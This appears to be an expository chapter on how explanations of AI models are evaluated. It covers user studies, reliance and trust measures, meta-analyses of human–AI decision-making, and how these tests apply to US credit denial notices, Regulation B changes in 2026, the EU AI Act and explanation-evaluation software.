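Researchers could try testing explanations on a large language model instead of people. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) mentions earlier work in which such a model loosely approximated people's understanding of explanations in ordinary language. A model like this could cheaply screen out bad explanations before a study. But its score is evidence about loan applicants only if someone has compared it with real applicants' answers, and a different group or task would need a new comparison.

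### Predicting what the model will do

In forward simulation, people study explanations of a model's outputs and then predict its output on further cases. The score is the share of predictions they get right. Mayne and colleagues tested language models' stated reasons in a similar way, but had other language models make the predictions.

Suppose two loan officers have never seen the bank's formula, and each receives a correct explanation of why the bank approved the applicant with income, savings and the favoured postcode. The first officer gets the rationale "steady income" and assumes the bank approves everyone who has one. At the usual threshold of 0.5, she correctly predicts the decision for all eight kinds of applicant. The second gets the baseline score of 0.2 and the Shapley attribution (0.4, 0.2, 0.1), and adds the numbers as points. He is right about seven kinds, but he wrongly expects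 the bank to approve someone with savings and the postcode but no income. He calculates that applicant's score as 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5, while the real score is 0.4.

The attribution contains no mistake, but it divides up one applicant's score, and the officer applied it to another applicant. His result therefore depends on both the explanation and how he interpreted its numbers.

Testers also need a baseline for the score, because someone who always guesses "refused" will score well if the bank refuses most applicants. They can use equal numbers of each outcome or give a second group no explanations. They have to hide the model's output during the test, since people could otherwise read off the answer.

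Prediction is only one of the abilities that make up understanding. The first officer can predict every decision the bank makes, but she doesn't know which applicants will repay, so she can't tell which decisions to overrule. Conversely, an officer might see from an explanation that the model used an outdated salary, and correct that decision, without being able to predict any others.

### An experiment with four levels of correctness

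Developers who make an explanation more faithful usually assume that its readers will understand the model better. Earlier experiments gave little support for this, partly because of how they were designed. Colin and colleagues, for example, found no clear link between correctness metrics and how well people predicted the model's output across several image tasks. But the methods they compared also differed in appearance and complexity, and people can often recognise what is in a picture without an explanation.

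*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a task designed so that neither expertise nor intuition would help. Each participant saw an unlabelled curve of 200 points and had to predict whether an AI would put it in Class A or Class B. The curve was a random walk with one added feature 30 points long, a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B. The random walk had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so participants couldn't easily see which one mattered. A heatmap over the curve marked the region that was supposed to have decided the classification.

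The researchers defined the AI's answer as the true class instead of using a trained model, so they knew the correct explanation exactly and could make it worse by a chosen amount. At 100% correctness, the heatmap was centred on the feature. For the other levels, they shifted it sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the feature, without changing its colours or general appearance.

The 200 participants lived in the UK or the US and had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one level of correctness. Everyone first made 20 predictions, learning the AI's answer after each one, then made 20 more without feedback, and only the second 20 counted. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI had used.

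| Correctness | Participants | Average share predicted correctly | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give a score of 50%. Lowering correctness from 100% to 70% reduced scores by 14.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2). Lowering it further to 55% made no meaningful difference, and Baer and colleagues could rule out an additional drop of 10 points or more. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, because the interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The pattern suggests a threshold between 70% and 100%, but four levels are too few to locate it. This uncertainty matters in practice because real explanation methods could plausibly differ in correctness by about as much as the two highest levels do.

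Participants' scores varied widely, which the averages don't show. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, a score that guessing would produce about 0.6% of the time. Many of the others stayed close to chance. When the explanations were 70% or 55% correct, nobody reached 16. Less correct explanations therefore reduced the number of people who worked out the task, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate.

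A fully correct heatmap didn't ensure success because it showed only where to look. Participants still had to discover that a peak meant Class A and a valley meant Class B. Six of the 51 described nothing but the heatmap when asked what the AI had used, so they may never have examined the curve under it. The study doesn't show why the rest failed. Some participants succeeded without describing the rule correctly. Of the 23 accurate participants, 12 named peaks or valleys, 9 named something else and 2 reported no pattern. Some may have learned to use the heatmap without an accurate idea of the rule, or been unable to put the rule into words.

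Every group received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the worst heatmaps were useless or misleading. Even at 55%, they covered more than half of the feature. The simulated AI was also always right, so an explanation that was right about the model was also right about the data. With real models, an explanation can be right about one and wrong about the other, as happens with suppressor features. The heatmaps also had only one kind of systematic error, a sideways shift, while real attributions can be wrong in many ways.

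### Asking people whether they understand or trust

Questionnaires are much easier to run than prediction tests. Baer and colleagues used five items from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which is common in this field although nobody has validated it psychometrically. When explanations were fully correct, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% correctness, 37% still agreed, although participants' predictions were barely better than guesses. The ratings correlated weakly to moderately with prediction accuracy when explanations were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), but at lower levels of correctness the correlations were mostly close to zero. A developer who had only the ratings would not have known how little most participants had learned.

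In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 seminar on evaluating explanations, Stumpf, Teso and Daly recommend measuring both perceived and actual understanding and comparing the two. People who overestimate their understanding may use a system too much, and people who underestimate it may use it too little. In a talk they summarise, Speith adds that researchers should state whether people are meant to understand the explanation, the output or the model. For example, an applicant can fully understand the sentence "your income was not steady" and still know almost nothing about the bank's model.

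Trust is harder to measure, because it is easy to confuse with reliance. Reliance is behaviour that a tester can observe, such as adopting the model's recommendation. But a loan officer may follow every recommendation without trusting the model, because the bank punishes her for overruling it. Stumpf and colleagues conclude that there is no distinct way to measure trust. Researchers use questionnaires, some of which also cover other concepts, or ask people how much they would bet on the model being right.

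It is also unclear whether an explanation should raise or lower trust. Baer and colleagues cite studies in which even incorrect explanations increased trust, and others in which nonsensical explanations reduced it. Greater trust in a bad model is harmful, so a trust score means little unless the tester knows how much trust the model deserves.

### Decisions with and without explanations

Most people who use a model want to make better decisions, and researchers can measure whether they do when the task has right answers. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 such studies. People who saw an AI's predictions with explanations did better than people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). Most of that gain may come from the predictions, because people who also saw explanations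 did only 0.09 standard deviations better (0.01 to 0.16) than people who saw the predictions alone. If scores follow a normal distribution, a random person with explanations would beat a random person with only predictions about 53% of the time.

Even this estimate may be too high. The gain over predictions alone was 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with a high risk. Haag also found no significant difference between attributions, counterfactuals and examples. The analysis left out studies in which people predict the model's output, so it provides no evidence about forward simulation.

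Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, used a stricter comparison, between people and AI together and whichever of the two was better alone. Across 74 studies, the combination did worse on average, and explanations didn't change this.

The two meta-analyses are consistent with each other. Suppose loan officers decide 70% of cases correctly alone and the model decides 85% correctly. The officers reach 80% with the model's advice and 81% when the advice comes with explanations. With explained advice, they do 11 points better than with no help and 1 point better than with unexplained advice, but 4 points worse than the model alone. Anyone who claims that explanations "improve decisions" needs to state the comparison.

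Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspect that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. They re-analysed the same 74 studies and found that the typical study had one session, no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. The median number of cases was 30. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% credible interval 0.11 to 0.48 worse). With explanations and feedback, the estimate was 0.30 better, but the interval ran from 0.18 worse to 0.48 better.

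Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can use feedback to check the AI's reliability. This is plausible, but the evidence does not establish it. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none of them varied it experimentally, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Good feedback would be hard to provide in lending, because loans take years to repay and the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

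Individual experiments have found benefits that an average can hide. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts working for incentive pay could make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic judged their own ability more accurately, and as a result delegated more often and more effectively. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that text explanations improved people's performance but required more mental effort, while visual explanations didn't improve performance significantly. Format may therefore matter in a given task, even though Haag found no general ranking of explanation types.

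### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and not when it is wrong. Average agreement with the model can't measure this. Suppose an officer decides 100 yes/no cases, and the model's advice is right in 80 and wrong in 20:

| | Follows right advice (of 80) | Follows wrong advice (of 20) | Agrees with the model | Decides correctly |
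|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 | 8 | 68% | 72% |
| With explanations | 66 | 18 | 84% | 68% |
| Always follows the model | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80% |

With explanations, the officer agrees with the model much more often, but she rejects 2 of the 20 wrong recommendations instead of 12 and makes fewer correct decisions overall. A bank that measured only agreement might still report that explanations had made its staff trust the system.

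The last row shows that accuracy isn't enough either. An officer who always follows the model has the best accuracy of the three but catches none of its mistakes, so she contributes nothing if the bank employs her to catch them. A study of reliance therefore has to report separately how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Combining the two rates into one score requires deciding how much worse it is to approve a bad loan than to refuse a good one, which depends on the lender.

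Agreement also overstates the influence of the advice, because the officer would often have reached the same decision alone. A tester can measure that influence by recording her own answer first, then showing her the recommendation and letting her change her mind. Stumpf and colleagues describe this method, which counts how often people switch when the model disagrees with them. If her first answer differs from the model's in 30 of the 100 cases, only those 30 can show whether its advice changes her mind. However, committing to an answer first may change how she treats the advice.

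Choosing how many model errors to include in the test is another difficulty. For a medical example with 20 images, the seminar's participants suggested including three, because more could quickly destroy people's trust and affect the other measurements. With three errors, each test subject's rate of following wrong advice can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Recruiting more subjects would make the average more precise, but it would still describe reactions to the same three images.

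### One standard measure or a measure for each task

Some researchers want all such studies to use the same set of measures. At the seminar, Stumpf called for consistent human-centred measures of understanding, satisfaction, trust and reliance. Speith had found nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications, many with overlapping names. The lack of common practice also wastes evidence. Haag had to exclude 82 reports because they had no suitable control group, and another 8 because the standard deviation of people's performance wasn't available. Leue and colleagues add that uniform definitions would help with certifying and auditing systems that explain themselves.

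Others doubt that any measure can be general. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 user studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*. They hold that an explanation's success depends on the user, the context, the model and the explanation itself, so they give guidelines for choosing what to measure in a given setting. The seminar report also supports this view. According to the report, reliance and the joint performance of people and AI are irrelevant to an audit, where the auditor's actual understanding matters more, and end users' satisfaction is less relevant when the goal is to improve a model. The same explanation could therefore correctly pass the engineer's test and correctly fail the loan officer's.

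The report's list for audits also includes the auditor's self-reported trust. This is a questionable choice for a decision on market approval, because ratings were only weakly related to demonstrated understanding in the experiment by Baer and colleagues.

The two sides also favour different kinds of experiment. Baer and colleagues simulated the AI so they could control exactly how correct each explanation was. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded studies with simulated AI because real models and explanation methods have limits that a design must take into account. Simulation can isolate a cause, while studies with real AI are more likely to predict what will happen in a hospital.

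Much of the disagreement disappears if the standard covers the procedure and leaves the criterion of success open. Every study of decisions could include a group that sees predictions without explanations, report reliance on right and wrong advice separately, and test participants' understanding as well as asking them about it. The people responsible for a particular use would still have to say who the readers are, what they need to do and which errors matter most. The definition by Leue and colleagues already works this way: it is the same for every system but leaves the person, the context and the goal to be filled in. Such a standard would make results comparable between similar tasks, but it would not give a single score for how understandable an explanation is to everybody.

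### Accountability and responsibility

Accountability depends on institutions, so even a good user study would not test it. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* places responsibility in the arrangement between people and the AI system, and lists four conditions for a person who oversees such a system: enough knowledge of the decision, control over their own actions, causal influence on the outcome, and intentions that fit their role.

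An explanation can help mainly with understanding a decision. If a bank's software sends out loan refusals before the loan officer opens the file, she can't influence them, however well she understands the reasons. An auditor would learn more about accountability at this bank by finding out who can reverse a refusal, how often they do, and who has to answer when a refused applicant complains.

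## How the tests are used in credit notices, audits and everyday practice

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires a creditor that turns down an applicant to send an adverse action notice, which either gives the principal reasons or tells the applicant that she has a right to them. Lenders who use complex models therefore have to decide which of a model's many influences were the principal ones. To do this, they have to choose between tests that researchers have not ranked.

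### The duty to state the principal reasons

Regulation B sets out the details of this duty. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe" the factors that the creditor actually considered or scored. If the creditor uses a scoring system, the notice may name only factors that the system scores, and it may not leave out a principal reason. The creditor doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice can list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The CFPB doesn't require a fixed number of reasons, but it thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

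These rules exclude some methods and make some metrics less relevant. Shapley values that average over people with the same known features can credit a feature the model never uses. A notice that named such a feature would break the rule about scored factors. Infidelity depends on the size of each attribution, but the notice doesn't state sizes, so a poor score alone wouldn't show that the notice is inaccurate.

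It is harder to say what makes a reason "principal". The commentary gives two example methods. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and name the factors on which she falls furthest short. The first uses the average among applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the second uses the average among all applicants. They can disagree, as these invented figures show:

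| Factor | Applicant's points | Average at or just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 10 | 20 | 35 |
| Savings | 10 | 25 | 30 |

The first method makes savings the main reason, with a shortfall of 15 points against 10. The second makes time in the job the main reason, with 25 against 20. The CFPB accepts both methods and any other that gives "substantially similar" results to either, but it sets no numerical threshold for "similar". Both methods also assume that every factor has its own points. In the loan model, the term 0.2AB depends on both income and savings, and neither method provides a way to divide it between them.

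### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

Nair and colleagues, researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, proposed a procedure for models with such interactions. Shanklin and colleagues use it as a case study. It has four steps:

1. Group related inputs into factors that a notice can name. For example, several measures of past borrowing become "credit history".
2. Choose an approved reference profile to compare the applicant with.
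3. Use Baseline Shapley to divide the difference between the two scores among the factors.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares, up to the chosen number of reasons.

The company later applied for a patent on the procedure, which doesn't show that it uses the procedure on real applicants.

Shanklin and colleagues ask which of these choices the legal setting supports. They find good reasons to use someone close to the pass mark as the reference profile. A notice explains why the bank refused an applicant rather than approving her, the first example method uses people who barely passed, and one purpose of the notice is to show applicants where they fell short. The procedure allows such a reference, but the published illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

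In the loan model, the explanation for a refusal depends on which applicant the refused person is compared with. Suppose the bank refuses someone with no income, no savings and no home in the favoured postcode, and that its notices give two reasons. Compared with an applicant who has all three, her score is 0.7 lower, with 0.4 due to income, 0.2 to savings and 0.1 to the postcode, so the notice names income and savings. Compared with an applicant who has only an income and just reaches the 0.5 needed for approval, her score is 0.3 lower, all of it due to income. The second comparison is more useful to her, because an income alone would have got her the loan and savings alone would not.

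Requiring a reference near the pass mark doesn't always determine which reason the notice gives. At a threshold of 0.6, the bank refuses an applicant who has only an income. The profile that just passes has an income and the favoured postcode, so the notice would name the postcode. A profile with an income and savings scores higher, at 0.8, but it also differs from hers in only one respect. Using it as the reference would make savings the reason. A bank that preferred not to mention postcodes could choose this second reference. That would weaken another purpose of the notices, which is to discourage discrimination by making creditors state the basis of their decisions.

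### Three defensible notices for one applicant

How to treat interactions between factors is less settled. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. A delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Baseline Shapley assigns 2 each to credit history and utilisation, so a notice that lists two reasons names the delinquency and the inquiries.

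We can compare this notice with two others, using "correcting" to mean changing a factor to its value in the reference profile:

| Reasons named | Average Shapley share | Average drop from correcting one of them | Drop from correcting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 2.75 | 2.75 | 5.5 |
| Credit history and utilisation | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Delinquency and utilisation | 2.5 | 3.5 | 7 |

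Each notice is best by one of the three measures, although credit history could replace utilisation in the last column. Suppose the utilisation figure is a clerical error. Correcting it would lower the log-odds by 4, but the bank's procedure gives the applicant no reason to check it. Shanklin and colleagues count this against the procedure, because notices are also meant to help people find mistakes in their records.

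However, they don't recommend ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking would credit neither. Baseline Shapley would assign half the penalty to each. The commentary doesn't specify which treatment is right, so a bank that uses Shapley shares still has to argue that the factors with the largest shares are the principal reasons.

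Shanklin and colleagues also show that the procedure is equivalent to maximising a version of faithfulness correlation. The tester replaces random groups of factors with the reference's values, then correlates the drop in the score with the share of the notice's factors in each group. In the example with four factors, the tester uses the right weights by replacing one factor in 4/11 of the draws, two in 3/11 and three in 4/11. The correlation is then 0.43 for credit history and utilisation, and 0.69 for delinquency and inquiries. No other pair of reasons scores higher. Notices that follow the procedure correctly would always get the best possible score on this metric, so a bank that used it to check its own notices could catch a programming error but not a poor choice of test.

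### Regulation B in late 2026

The CFPB amended Regulation B this year in a final rule of April 22 (*12 CFR Part 1002*). It removed the "effects test" and stated that ECOA doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability, or liability for a practice because of its unequal effects on different groups. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It took effect on July 21, the date GAO had given in its report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

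The duty to send notices is not among the listed changes. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that this duty remains, as does the ban on disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected characteristic). In 2025, the CFPB withdrew a circular about complex models that had told creditors using AI not to rely on its sample checklist of reasons when those reasons were inaccurate. It also withdrew a related circular, but the commentary's own accuracy requirement still applies.

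Two lawsuits challenge the April rule. Plaintiffs filed the first in Washington in May and did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward Under Lengthy Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that written arguments will run until January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on October 29 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). On November 8, Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026) described the amended regulation as in effect.

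For now, this affects the legal importance of bias tests more than that of faithfulness tests. A lender no longer violates Regulation B merely because the postcode term lowers one group's scores, but it still does if its notice leaves out the postcode when that was a principal reason. A separate rule of May 1 also dropped denial reasons from the data that small-business lenders must report, so outsiders will have less material for checking the reasons those lenders state.

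### What the EU AI Act asks of explanations

The EU's AI Act is product safety legislation, and its duties depend on how risky a system's use is. According to Seth and Sankarapu, Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent and interpretable. Krutský, Němeček and colleagues write in *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* that Article 86 establishes a right to explanation for high-risk systems. This right covers all high-risk areas except critical infrastructure; those covered include education, employment and access to essential services.

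Krutský and colleagues report a dispute over whether the Act requires explanation methods at all. That dispute would be unlikely if the Act prescribed a faithfulness metric or a pass mark, so an auditor can't look up the score that an explanation must reach. Seth and Sankarapu argue that compliance will be difficult to ensure without standardised metrics.

Krutský and colleagues propose a way to choose which properties an explanation should have, and they hope it could inform technical standards. Of six properties, they treat faithfulness as essential everywhere and select others according to the area of use and the audience. For decisions about access to resources, such as loans, they emphasise actionability and verifiability. An explanation is verifiable, in their sense, if an expert can compare it with what is already known. An explanation for the applicant should also be intuitive.

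A notice that gives only "length of residence" satisfies the US commentary on this point but does poorly on actionability, since it doesn't tell her what to change. The framework also leaves the hardest step to whoever writes a standard. Because it defines faithfulness as being "faithful to the model's behavior", they would still have to choose between the three notices in the example above.

### What evaluation software computes

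In practice, many of these choices come packaged in software. Seth and Sankarapu sort most existing metrics into six categories: faithfulness, robustness, complexity, localisation (whether the explanation highlights the relevant region), randomisation (whether it reacts to changes in the model or the data) and axioms such as completeness. In 2025 they reviewed the main tools:

| Tool | Main use | Limitation, according to Seth and Sankarapu |
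|---|---|---|
| Quantus | scoring explanations of image classifiers | trouble matching human judgement |
| OpenXAI | benchmarking explanation methods | relies on synthetic data |
| M4 | benchmarking faithfulness | ignores robustness |
| Captum | computing attributions | no standard comparison across models |
| Ferret | methods such as LIME and SHAP on text | text models only |
| Inseq | models that generate text | narrow range of tasks |

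The complaint about Quantus is debatable, because a faithful explanation should look wrong to people when the model's reasons are strange. PGI and PGU, the prediction gaps for important and unimportant features, come from OpenXAI.

None of the six categories covers accessibility, bias detection or equal quality across groups, although an auditor can measure the last of these by running a faithfulness metric on each group separately. The complexity category is meant to include how easily users can understand an explanation, but most complexity formulas measure only its size. Seth and Sankarapu add that most explanation methods handle only one type of data, so they can't show how a model combines, for example, a medical scan with a written report.

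A library also can't determine which comparison the law favours. Suppose it replaces removed features with zero by default. The refused applicant with no income, savings or favoured postcode is then identical to the baseline, so removing features changes nothing. Every possible rationale scores 0 on comprehensiveness, and the software can't distinguish a good notice from a bad one. The user has to supply a baseline near the pass mark, which she will do only if she knows the default is unsuitable.

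### How researchers and practitioners check explanations

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods, and 15 of them (44.1%) said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. With so few respondents, the share in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 61%, even if the sample were random.

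Respondents described how they had evaluated explanations in a recent project, and could give several answers:

| How they evaluated explanations | Respondents (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Comparison with expert knowledge | 15 |
| Sanity checks | 13 |
| Quantitative metrics | 12 |
| Did not evaluate faithfulness, or assumed it | 8 |
| User studies | 4 |

The most common check relies on experts who know the subject but not the model's reasons, so it tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Respondents also often chose their methods for convenience, with 18 citing ease of implementation or good documentation and only 10 citing rigorous research. Only three named regulatory compliance as a goal, so the survey provides little evidence about people in the bank's position.

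Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that practitioners ignore metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter for real work. This may be true, but their figures don't establish it, because practitioners might also skip metrics for lack of time. 26 respondents said that explanations had helped significantly or moderately, but the paper warns that satisfied users may have been more likely to take part. People who can't check an explanation may also find a wrong one helpful.

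Published research has a similar gap. More than half of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study. The researchers used a language model to read the papers, and its errors matter most for small percentages like this one. If the model had wrongly found a user study in 5% of the papers without one, these mistakes would make up more than 40% of the reported 11%. The analysis also left out conferences on human–computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

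As a remedy, they propose testing whether a metric predicts how well people perform a specific task before using it as a substitute for that task. For credit notices, a researcher could plant an error in applicants' records, send them notices chosen by different metrics, and count how many find the error. In the utilisation example, this would show how much the Shapley ranking hinders people who need to correct a mistake. It would not show whether that ranking is right for other purposes, such as discouraging discrimination.

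### Explanations as evidence of privacy or resilience

An auditor may also want to use explanations to show that the model itself has some desirable property. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* observes that most such properties already have metrics that don't involve explanations. Little research has explored how explanations could demonstrate or certify these properties, with fairness as the main exception. The paper lists privacy, resilience (security and safety), generalisation and performance among the properties that still need this research.

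An attribution for one loan applicant doesn't show whether the model leaks its training data, because it measures how her own features affected her score, not whether the model has memorised someone else's record. It could be perfectly faithful whether or not the model leaks. To test for this privacy risk, an auditor could take 100 people whose records the bank used in training and 100 whose records it didn't, and try to tell them apart from the model's outputs. A success rate near 50% would mean that this attack worked no better than guessing.

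Some explanations provide evidence about the model's resilience. A proof that "steady income" is a sufficient reason at the threshold of 0.5 also proves that nobody can turn an approval into a refusal by tampering with the applicant's savings or postcode. This guarantee holds only if the income entry stays the same, and the proof doesn't establish whether an attacker could forge that entry.

To show that explanations are evidence of such a property, researchers would need models known to have it and models known to lack it. They could then test whether auditors tell the two apart more often with explanations than without, as Adebayo and colleagues did for models that relied on a planted cue. Until such a test succeeds, an auditor who wants to know whether the loan model leaks records should attack the model directly.
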